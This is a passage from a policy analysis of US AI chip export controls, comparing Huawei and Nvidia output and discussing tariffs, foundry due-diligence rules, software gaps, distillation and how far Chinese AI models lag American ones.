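| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| **All Huawei** | **1.5 million** | **0.59** | **880,000** |
| **All Nvidia** | **5.9 million** | **3.9** | **23 million** |

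Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but its chips provide less than 4% as much total computing power. Chip counts can also exaggerate Huawei's own growth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. If those had all been 910Cs, an 88% rise in the number of chips in 2026 would have meant only about 40% more computing power, because most of the 2026 chips are slower than the 910C.

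H100-equivalents can overstate how well a chip performs in practice. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100 in practice, compared with 79% on paper. If every Ascend chip fell short by the same proportion, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would perform like about 670,000 H100s.

The totals are very uncertain. The Substrate's forecast for Ascends made in China in 2026, covered in the previous section, is only about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure is three times as high, at 540,000, even without the 910Cs, which use foreign memory and often foreign dies. Huawei reportedly forecasts $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. That also looks low for 1.5 million chips, because it works out at $8,000 each, although Huawei keeps some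 chips for its own data centres.

Other Chinese designers are much smaller. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. If they were all its Siyuan 590, which is 80% as fast as Nvidia's A100, they would add about 76,000 H100-equivalents. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to Nvidia's H20. At the H20's speed, those would equal about 15,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power from Chinese chip makers, which puts the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

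### CFR's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia

McGuire's December 2025 analysis for CFR multiplied each company's expected production by its chips' advertised performance. At the time, public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. McGuire used the top of that range for his main case and doubled it for a high case.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, main case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
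| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, main case | about 2.5% | under 3% | 1% |
| The same, high case | 5% | 4–5% | 2% |

He assumed that half of Huawei's 2026 chips would be 910Cs and the rest 950s. For Nvidia, he assumed that each new chip would make up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second.

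Later evidence supports his conclusion more than his forecast of Huawei's production. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 matches his high case, which he considered very aggressive. Its estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 falls halfway between his two cases. But Huawei's computing power is still under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. The two analyses aren't fully independent, since both rely on company roadmaps and advertised speeds.

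McGuire wrote that Huawei would not have a chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027. But in September Huawei moved its target date for the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. The new date is a company target reported by Chinese state media, and Huawei will still need enough HBM to make the chip in large numbers.

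Epoch AI's longer forecast separates two causes of the gap, assuming that Huawei can use only Chinese HBM:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In this forecast, Nvidia's output of computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 times in 2028 (11 × 9), when Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents. China's memory supply catches up quickly, but Nvidia's faster chips cancel out much of the gain. The model leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR, so it estimates only the output that Chinese HBM could support.

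### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

CSIS argues that the export controls have helped China's chip industry more than they have hindered it. Before the controls, Chinese chip makers generally preferred foreign equipment, and domestic equipment had 10% to 15% of the market. That share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. It reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. CSIS believes that companies switched to Chinese equipment because they feared losing foreign suppliers, after years of official pressure had failed to persuade them.

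A counterargument is that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency regardless of export controls. CSIS dates the government's largest effort to 2014 and 2015 and estimates public funding at $150 billion so far. McGuire sees Huawei's weak output as evidence that the controls work, and CSIS agrees that they have kept China from moving past 7 nm in the near term.

These claims are partly compatible. CSIS says the recent gains probably reflect sales to factories that make older types of chip, while McGuire's claim is about the most advanced chips. China could quickly replace foreign machines in factories that make older chips and still be short of AI chips.

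It is harder to show that the controls caused the gains, because Beijing has also ordered companies to buy Chinese products and restricted imports of Nvidia chips, both of which would raise the domestic share. CXMT has also benefited from the worldwide memory shortage. Ang (2026), in *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*, found that experts disagreed about whether the company's rise would outlast the shortage.

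Comparing different types of machine would help show whether export controls or government orders are the main cause of Chinese suppliers' gains. If the controls are the main cause, the gains should be largest where foreign machines need a licence, and should have followed each new rule. If government orders are the main cause, the gains should be similar for machines that companies can still import freely. Sales of bonding machines, which are mostly uncontrolled, fit the first pattern. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, so Chinese companies evidently still buy foreign machines when they can. This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one supplier and some of the buyers may have been stockpiling.

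The best evidence on whether a shortage of machines still limits China's AI chip production would be the number of working 7 nm and 5 nm wafers SMIC makes each month, and how many of them come from lines with Chinese equipment. SMIC doesn't publish these figures. A sharp rise in output from those lines would support CSIS, while a stall in SMIC's output as its imported machines wore out would support the defenders of the controls.

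### Closing foreign factories to hidden Chinese customers

American rules also bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad, but Huawei got round them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. McGuire estimates that Huawei obtained nearly three million Ascend dies this way in 2023 and 2024.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to check such orders more carefully. BIS's presumption that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip applies to those made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes three ways for a manufacturer to overcome that presumption:

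1. The chip's designer has US approval or authorisation.
2. The foundry verifies the chip itself.
3. A packaging company with US approval confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

For comparison, the H100 has 80 billion transistors. Small designers without approval mostly used the second and third routes.

The November 2026 rule closes those two routes to any designer that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Russia or another country on certain BIS lists, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS wants to prevent a Chinese-owned company in South-East Asia from dividing an AI chip into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each and ordering them from a Taiwanese or South Korean foundry.

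Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a 10-billion-transistor chip for factory cameras and has it made in South Korea. Before November, a packaging company with US approval could clear the chip by confirming the transistor count. Now the start-up needs approval or authorisation as a designer, or the manufacturer needs an export licence. A similar company in Japan can still use the old routes. A front company in Japan could also use them if it hid its Chinese owner, so the rule still depends on foundries investigating their customers.

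### The software gap

Developers usually program AI chips through software that divides the work among each chip's circuits and coordinates thousands of chips. Most AI developers already know Nvidia's version, CUDA. Huawei first released its own, CANN, in 2018. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as prone to bugs, poorly documented and unstable.

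Software can matter as much as hardware. In SemiAnalysis tests on the same type of Nvidia rack, one program for running models produced nearly five times as much text per second as another. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei has responded by publishing much of CANN's code and making Ascend chips work with PyTorch, a popular programming framework. It also designed the Ascend 950 to support CUDA's style of programming. American export controls may help improve CANN, because Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to find and fix its faults.

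Huawei also makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips in one fast network, compared with 72 chips in a standard Nvidia rack, and a new system will join 8,192. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips shares links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on good software. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

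Some Chinese companies have trained large models on domestic chips. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, which ran at 30% of their peak speed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C and also ran at 30% of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 weeks.

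DeepSeek V4, released in preview in April 2026, is a less clear case. DeepSeek said it had optimised the model for Ascend chips, but that may only mean that the model runs well on them, not that it was trained on them. Running a finished model is much easier than training one, because it takes fewer chips and a failure doesn't threaten weeks of progress.

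## Gains and losses for chip makers and AI developers

Nvidia and AMD have lost most of their AI chip business in China, but both have grown quickly by selling to other customers. Chinese developers have found it much harder to replace Nvidia's chips. In the United States, companies with very large data centres are best placed to use the chips that export controls free up, and a wider tariff would hurt them least.

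### Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China

Customers based in China and Hong Kong provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue until April 2025, when the United States began to require an export licence for its H20 chip. The table combines annual figures from Nvidia's *Segment Information* with the accounts it filed for the six months to July 2026.

| Period | Total revenue | From customers based in China | Share |
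|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9bn | $12.3bn | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5bn | $25.0bn | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9bn | $19.7bn | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8bn | $12.4bn | 7% |

China's share of Nvidia's sales was 22% in the quarter to April 2025 and averaged 6% over the next nine months. In the year to January 2022, the last full year before the first export controls, it was about 26%, though Nvidia counted sales by billing address at the time.

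Even the recent figures overstate how many Nvidia chips go to Chinese AI data centres. Nvidia counts revenue by where its direct customer has its headquarters, so sales to a Chinese manufacturer that builds servers for Europe count as Chinese revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, customers headquartered in China spent $7.9 billion, but Nvidia took in less than $0.9 billion from shipping H200-family data-centre chips to China.

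Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market has also fallen. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the share was at least 90% before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41% of the market, and Huawei made about half of those sales.

If China had still provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia would have sold about $47 billion there, $27 billion more than it did. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put China's data-centre market at a similar figure, about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 investor call. Both figures hold only if Nvidia could have made the extra chips.

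Nvidia lost sales because of Chinese policy as well as American controls. In August 2025, after Washington had begun granting H20 licences, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if political obstacles eased (Fortune, 2025). Actual sales were about $50 million, largely because Beijing discouraged purchases.

AMD had a similar experience, on a smaller scale, with the MI308, its own chip for China. In the second quarter of 2025, it took an $800 million charge, mainly for unsold stock. In the fourth quarter, it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China and reversed $360 million of the charge, which left a net cost of about $440 million for the year.

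### The chip makers' argument

Chip makers argue that lost sales leave them less money for research and send Huawei customers who would otherwise have stayed with American products. The research argument is weak for Nvidia, which spent 8.6% of its revenue on research and development in the year to January 2026, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. At that rate, an extra $27 billion of sales would have added about $2.3 billion to its $18.6 billion research budget.

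Nvidia could easily have found that money elsewhere. In the quarter to July 2026 it spent $7.1 billion on research, 64% more than a year earlier, and returned $25.7 billion to shareholders in dividends and buybacks. AMD has less to spare, and the MI308 charge pushed it into an operating loss of $134 million in the second quarter of 2025. But a year later its operating expenses, which include research, had risen by 32%.

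The concern about Huawei is more serious because each sale helps pay for its next chip and gives developers a reason to learn its software. Chan says the controls have pushed Chinese AI developers to work with Huawei and Cambricon on making models and chips compatible. Huawei's move towards Nvidia's style of programming makes it easier for developers to switch from Nvidia, though it should also make it easier to switch back.

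These habits could spread beyond China through open models, whose weights developers publish for anyone to run. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Chan. Nvidia warns investors that demand for its products could fall if open models run mainly on competitors' hardware. For now, Huawei's shortage of HBM limits how many chips it could sell abroad, even if Chinese models run well on them.

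The argument is stronger as a criticism of past controls than as a case for approving more sales now, because more American licences would not win back customers Beijing is steering towards Huawei.

### When chips can go to other customers

A common argument is that factories and memory suppliers limit Nvidia's output, so other customers will buy whatever China doesn't. Recent results support this. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that cloud capacity was sold out and that even the company's older chips were fully in use, according to TrendForce. A year later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, with only 2% coming from licensed sales to China. It forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B,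 up 103% YoY* (2026)).

AMD has also grown without relying much on sales to China. It had record revenue of $9.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 with no MI308 sales there. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that a year later the company's data-centre revenue had risen by 97% to $8.5 billion, although that figure includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips.

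Nvidia can redirect supply most easily before production starts, when it can still use the same wafers, memory and packaging for another chip. It says it has been unable to pass any of the 25% tariff on to its Chinese customers, so it may earn more by selling elsewhere. If an H200 earns the company's average gross margin of 75%, a tariff on the full price would cut gross profit on each $100 of sales from $75 to $50.

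That also means Chinese buyers would not pay the extra amount assumed in the earlier levy example. Prices for H200 servers in mainland China have tripled, so resellers seem to be collecting much of the gain from scarcity that Nvidia might have expected.

Chip makers find it harder to redirect chips they have already made. Fortune (2025) reported that after taking a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, Nvidia sold some of the stock to customers outside China, but the benefit was only $180 million in the following quarter. AMD reversed much of its own charge only in the quarter when it resumed selling MI308s to China. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of 2026, so even a chip with buyers around the world can be hard to sell once customers prefer newer ones.

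The reply will also fail if supply catches up with demand. Nvidia increased its commitments to buy components and production capacity from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and it warns that it may be unable to reduce them if demand falls. In that case, a $50 billion Chinese market could fill otherwise idle factories. Suppliers also decide how much capacity to build based partly on expected orders, so permanently closing a large market could eventually mean fewer factories. The reply is therefore convincing for the shortage of 2025 and 2026, but less so for the next decade.

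### More chips for American developers

The same shortage means that controls on China can leave more chips for American developers. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 carries 288. As a rough estimate based on memory alone, if Nvidia had built H200s for all 3.4 million chips in the Chinese licence applications, they would have used as much memory as about 1.7 million B300s. That is more than a quarter of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

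This is an upper limit on the gain, because some of the applications were for AMD chips and Nvidia could have filled others from stock. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong are a bad outcome for developers everywhere, because they contain as much memory as about 290,000 B300s and no one is using them.

American developers would not get all of the freed chips either. Customers headquartered in the United States provided 70% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year. Some of the chips sold to other customers also reach American users through Taiwanese manufacturers. BIS already forbids exporters from delaying American orders to supply H200s to China, and bills in Congress would give American buyers broader priority.

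American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites a much higher figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which gives US firms 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That total consists of 67% for Nvidia, 18% for Google and 11% for Amazon, so the index assigns capacity to the company that designed the chips, and an Nvidia chip in Paris or Shanghai counts as American. The 96% shows how much of the world's AI hardware comes from companies under American export law, but not how much American developers can use.

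A larger supply of chips doesn't help start-ups that lack the data-centre space to use them. Large cloud companies accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia says that smaller cloud companies and model developers want more computing power but often can't get the long contracts or credit they need to build for it. It has therefore promised to buy capacity that some AI cloud companies can't sell to others, with these commitments totalling $36 billion by July 2026. Export controls on China can ease a chip shortage elsewhere, but smaller developers may still depend on Nvidia for finance.

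### Why a wider tariff would favour large companies

The 25% tariff modelled earlier, which covers all servers, would raise the cost of an hour of computing by 21%. Large cloud companies could pay the tariff more easily than smaller operators because they finance much of their construction from their own cash. Nvidia also gives some customers with strong credit ratings extra time to pay for large orders. A smaller operator might have to borrow to pay the tariff before its servers earned anything.

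If the new tariff kept the present exemption for AI data centres with more than 100 megawatts of new load, many large companies wouldn't have to pay it. At 12 kilowatts per server, including cooling, 100 megawatts can power about 8,300 H200 servers, which cost $2.5 billion at $300,000 each. An operator adding 40 megawatts would owe $250 million on $1 billion of servers, while a rival adding 150 megawatts would owe nothing.

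The smaller operator would struggle to recover that money from its customers. If exempt companies set the market price, it would have to accept a lower profit or lose business. A tariff without exemptions would distort competition less, though it would raise total costs more. CCIA wants to remove the size limit and exempt all equipment for American data centres.

The exemption for start-ups offers limited help because most AI start-ups rent computing power from cloud companies, which import the servers. A start-up that qualifies can still pay higher rental prices if its cloud company doesn't qualify.

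Large companies could also avoid the tariff by putting new training sites abroad or using chips covered by a manufacturer's duty-free quota. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which gives them more choice over where the chips are made. A small company usually has to take the servers its supplier offers.

Machines are becoming more expensive too. CCIA calculates from census data that the United States imported 24% fewer processing units from Mexico in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, while their total value more than doubled, so the average price rose to at least 2.6 times its earlier level. Some of this increase must reflect a move towards larger systems and more expensive memory, but a percentage tariff on machines at these prices is still hard for small buyers to afford.

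### How Chinese developers cope with scarcity

Chinese developers who buy servers at mainland resale prices face a much larger cost increase than an American tariff would cause. In the earlier chip-hour calculation, paying $900,000 instead of $300,000 for an eight-chip server would raise the server's part of the cost from $1.34 to $4.01, and the total from $1.96 to $4.63 if storage, networking, building and electricity costs stayed the same. Developers with licensed H200s or contracts abroad can pay less, but most can't get as many of either as they want.

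Shortages of computing power have sometimes limited users directly. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for nearly three weeks, citing a shortage of server capacity. When it resumed, it offered off-peak discounts of up to 75% to spread demand. Export controls were only part of the cause. DeepSeek's popularity had just surged, and American companies also restrict heavy users when they run short of computing power.

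Prices for using Chinese models have generally stayed low, partly because their developers have worked hard on efficiency. Chan describes several of their methods:

- **Mixture of experts** uses only part of a model for each piece of text.
- **Sparse and linear attention** reduce the work of relating one part of a long text to another. Moonshot designed a version for texts of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words).
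- **Quantisation** stores a model's numbers less precisely, often in 4 bits, so that it needs less memory. Some research has found that this makes models less accurate when developers take it too far.

American developers use such methods too, but Chan says necessity has made them more central to Chinese research.

A developer with few chips also has to choose between training its next model and serving users of the current one, because a training run can occupy chips for months. Beijing's import policy pushes developers to use Nvidia chips for training and Chinese ones for serving. This suits the strengths of each but makes developers' services depend on the supply of domestic chips.

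Publishing a model's weights is another way to relieve the pressure of scarce chips, because users can then run the model on their own hardware, but the company gives up revenue. Chan notes that American companies, which mostly keep their best models closed, have earned far more from them. Companies also publish weights for commercial reasons, such as attracting developers, so scarcity is probably only one motive.

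Chinese start-ups would have less computing power than leading American AI companies even without controls, because they have less money. Alibaba, one of China's richest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But access to chips matters more for the largest Chinese companies. Judging by their reported $35 billion of graphics-card orders, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could have afforded many more H200s than they received.

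### Access for developers in other countries

Developers outside the United States and China can benefit from chips that China doesn't get, but their access depends on American rules that have changed repeatedly. The table shows what a local cloud company would need in order to import 1,000 B300s, assuming it has no Chinese owner or customers.

| Company's country | 2023 rules | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
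|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No licence | Exempt, subject to certification | No licence |
| Poland | No licence | Licence, within a national cap | No licence |
| India | No licence | Licence, within a national cap | No licence |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence | Licence, within a national cap | Licence |
| Malaysia | No licence | Licence, within a national cap | Licence |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have divided the European Union's single market by treating Germany as a favoured country and Poland as a limited one. European companies no longer face that division, but they must still check whether a Chinese customer would put them above the remote-access threshold. Nvidia says controls have also restricted how some buyers use, repair and resell its products. This may make it harder for companies to sell old chips to pay for new ones.

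Indian developers gained more from the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped India at about 14,000 B300s over three years unless its government agreed to security conditions. The Gulf states have needed licences throughout, but approvals can be generous. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. If those are B300s, each company's allowance is about two and a half times the rule's cap for its entire country. This system works well for a company with strong support from its own government and the US government, but a small Gulf start-up is more likely to have to rent chips.

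In Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, developers can still rent from both local and American cloud companies, although the local ones now need licences for new chips. Developers might pay less for a time if data centres lose Chinese customers and need to fill the space. But developers will have fewer suppliers to choose from if local cloud companies can't expand.

Frequent rule changes make planning harder even where no licence is required. A data centre takes years to plan, and between January 2025 and November 2026 a Malaysian company had to prepare for a national cap, then for no new limit, and then for a licence requirement. Nvidia warns that the threat of further controls makes customers favour suppliers that seem less likely to face them. American restrictions on AI models give customers another reason to do so. American Action Forum notes that in 2026 the Trump administration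 restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models over security concerns. Few customers can switch yet, because Huawei has few chips to spare and the other large suppliers of AI chips are also American.

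## The effect on the pace of AI progress and on China's lag

A 25% tariff on all imported servers would set American AI developers back by about five weeks. A tenfold shortage of compute, which many Chinese developers face, should in theory cause a delay of more than a year. Yet on most measures in 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only three to seven months, and nobody knows how much of that lag the export controls caused.

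### From lost compute to lost time

The compute that leading developers use to train a model has grown by a fairly steady factor each year. Call that factor g. A developer with k times less compute than the leader can match today's leading training run once its own compute has grown k-fold, which takes

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take g = 4 as an illustration. If construction costs rise by 15.6%, as in CCIA's estimate, a developer with a fixed budget gets 1.156 times less compute. The delay is 0.145 ÷ 1.386, or 0.105 years, which is a little over five weeks. A tenfold shortage costs 20 months.

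According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), frontier training compute has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 each year. The table uses all three rates.

| Shortage | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% higher costs | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 21% higher cost per chip-hour | 7 weeks | 6 weeks | 11 weeks |
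| Half the compute | 6 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| A tenth of the compute | 20 months | 17 months | 30 months |

A given shortage causes a longer delay when compute grows more slowly, and growth at the frontier may well slow. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's chip supply, and that once they use a much larger share of all AI compute, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. Developers have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing replaced that source of growth, g would fall from 5 to about 3.6, and a tenfold shortage would cause a delay of 22 months.

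The tariff causes a one-time delay. A developer that pays 15.6% more stays about five weeks behind where it would have been. China's lag could grow every year. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and a follower's only 2.5-fold, k doubles every year and the formula adds five months of lag each year.

Export controls can also speed up American developers. By the previous section's estimate, filling every Chinese licence application for H200s would have used as much memory as about 1.7 million B300s, more than a quarter of Nvidia's output this year. Leaving those B300s to other customers gives them up to 1.4 times as much Nvidia hardware, a gain of up to 11 weeks at g = 5. This upper limit is larger than the loss from the tariff.

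The formula treats compute as the only thing that improves models, so it leaves out better methods. It also assumes that developers don't spend more when prices rise, although the largest cloud companies raised their budgets while memory prices soared. And it doesn't account for how developers divide compute between experiments, training and serving users. These omissions matter a great deal for China but little for the American tariff, because the tariff's estimated effect is a matter of weeks either way.

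### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI has the longest record of China's lag. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. For each day since 2023, its researchers measured how long it had been since the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point as equal. By the end of 2025, the lag had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the top of the index in those years was American.

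Most newer measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair stand-in for comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. However, it leaves out closed Chinese models.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that the best open model on general benchmarks on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch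 AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later cybersecurity result for Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | China and US, general | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, general | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Open and closed, cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
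| Epoch AI | Open and closed, photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Open and closed, general | December 2026 | 3 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define catching up differently. In its 2026 comparison, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it won in at least 5% of the samples, which gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher gives a lag of six months. The average gap of eight index points supports the longer figure, because the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

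The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days by 3 December. If a developer releases a model every six months and each one is two months behind on its first day, the developer's lag grows from two months to eight before each new release, and averages five.

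China's measured lag also depends on what is tested. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The drop was bigger for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the long attack than a model seven months older that had not led the field. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

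These differences help explain how China could lag in cyber capabilities while rivalling the best American models on other benchmarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released ten weeks later and which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks did not test cyber capabilities. In October, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was still six to seven months behind, at the low end of Amodei's range.

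The trend in the lag is harder to determine than its size. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, at 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95, with no steady direction. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such forecasts have a poor record. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open models would catch up on that date, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days that day.

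### A lag shorter than the compute gap

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored just below OpenAI's o3, which was almost seven months older. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train it and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, its flagship at the time, though Epoch labels the second figure speculative. By these estimates, GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute. With g = 5, the formula gives a lag of 21 months, about three times the actual lag.

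Better methods account for much of the difference. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute. If everyone learns of them at about the same time, the formula becomes ln(k) ÷ ln(g × a), where a is the yearly gain in efficiency. If a = 3, for example, a 16-fold gap produces a lag of 12 months instead of 21.

DeepSeek improved its models during 2025 with almost no increase in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, released in January, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2, released that December. The score rose from 139 to 145. The American frontier gained about 12 points over a similar period, so DeepSeek progressed at more than 40% of that pace.

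One of its methods is mixture of experts, described in the previous section. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A common rule puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would also have performed better. Google researchers had developed the idea of using only some parameters for each token in language models years earlier.

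A follower also saves on experiments. Suppose a leader spends 90% of its research compute on experiments and 10% on the final run. If a rival can learn from the leader's results which two-thirds of the experiments to skip, it can produce the same model with 40% of the compute. This works even if the leader publishes little. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and disclosed little about its training, but the release showed that training a model to reason at length before answering improved its answers. DeepSeek matched o1-preview with R1 in 130 days and then published its method, which other developers could use.

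This is why the gap tends to narrow and widen in cycles. According to SemiAnalysis, followers catch up with one generation of frontier models just as the leaders move to the next. On the firm's composite of four benchmarks, DeepSeek's V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

### Distillation

A follower can learn from a leader's model more directly through distillation. The follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions, saves the answers and any reasoning shown with them, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. The leader has already paid for the long search needed to train its model to answer well.

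DeepSeek tested how much a small model gains from training on a stronger model's output. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model by trial and error, the method it had used for R1, and another on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. On a mathematics competition, the first copy solved 47% of the problems and the second 73%. For a small model, training on the examples worked better than trial and error alone and took far less compute. DeepSeek added that surpassing the model that supplies the examples may still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

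In February 2026 Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, accused the three companies of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That volume is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, which is large enough to matter, but it doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

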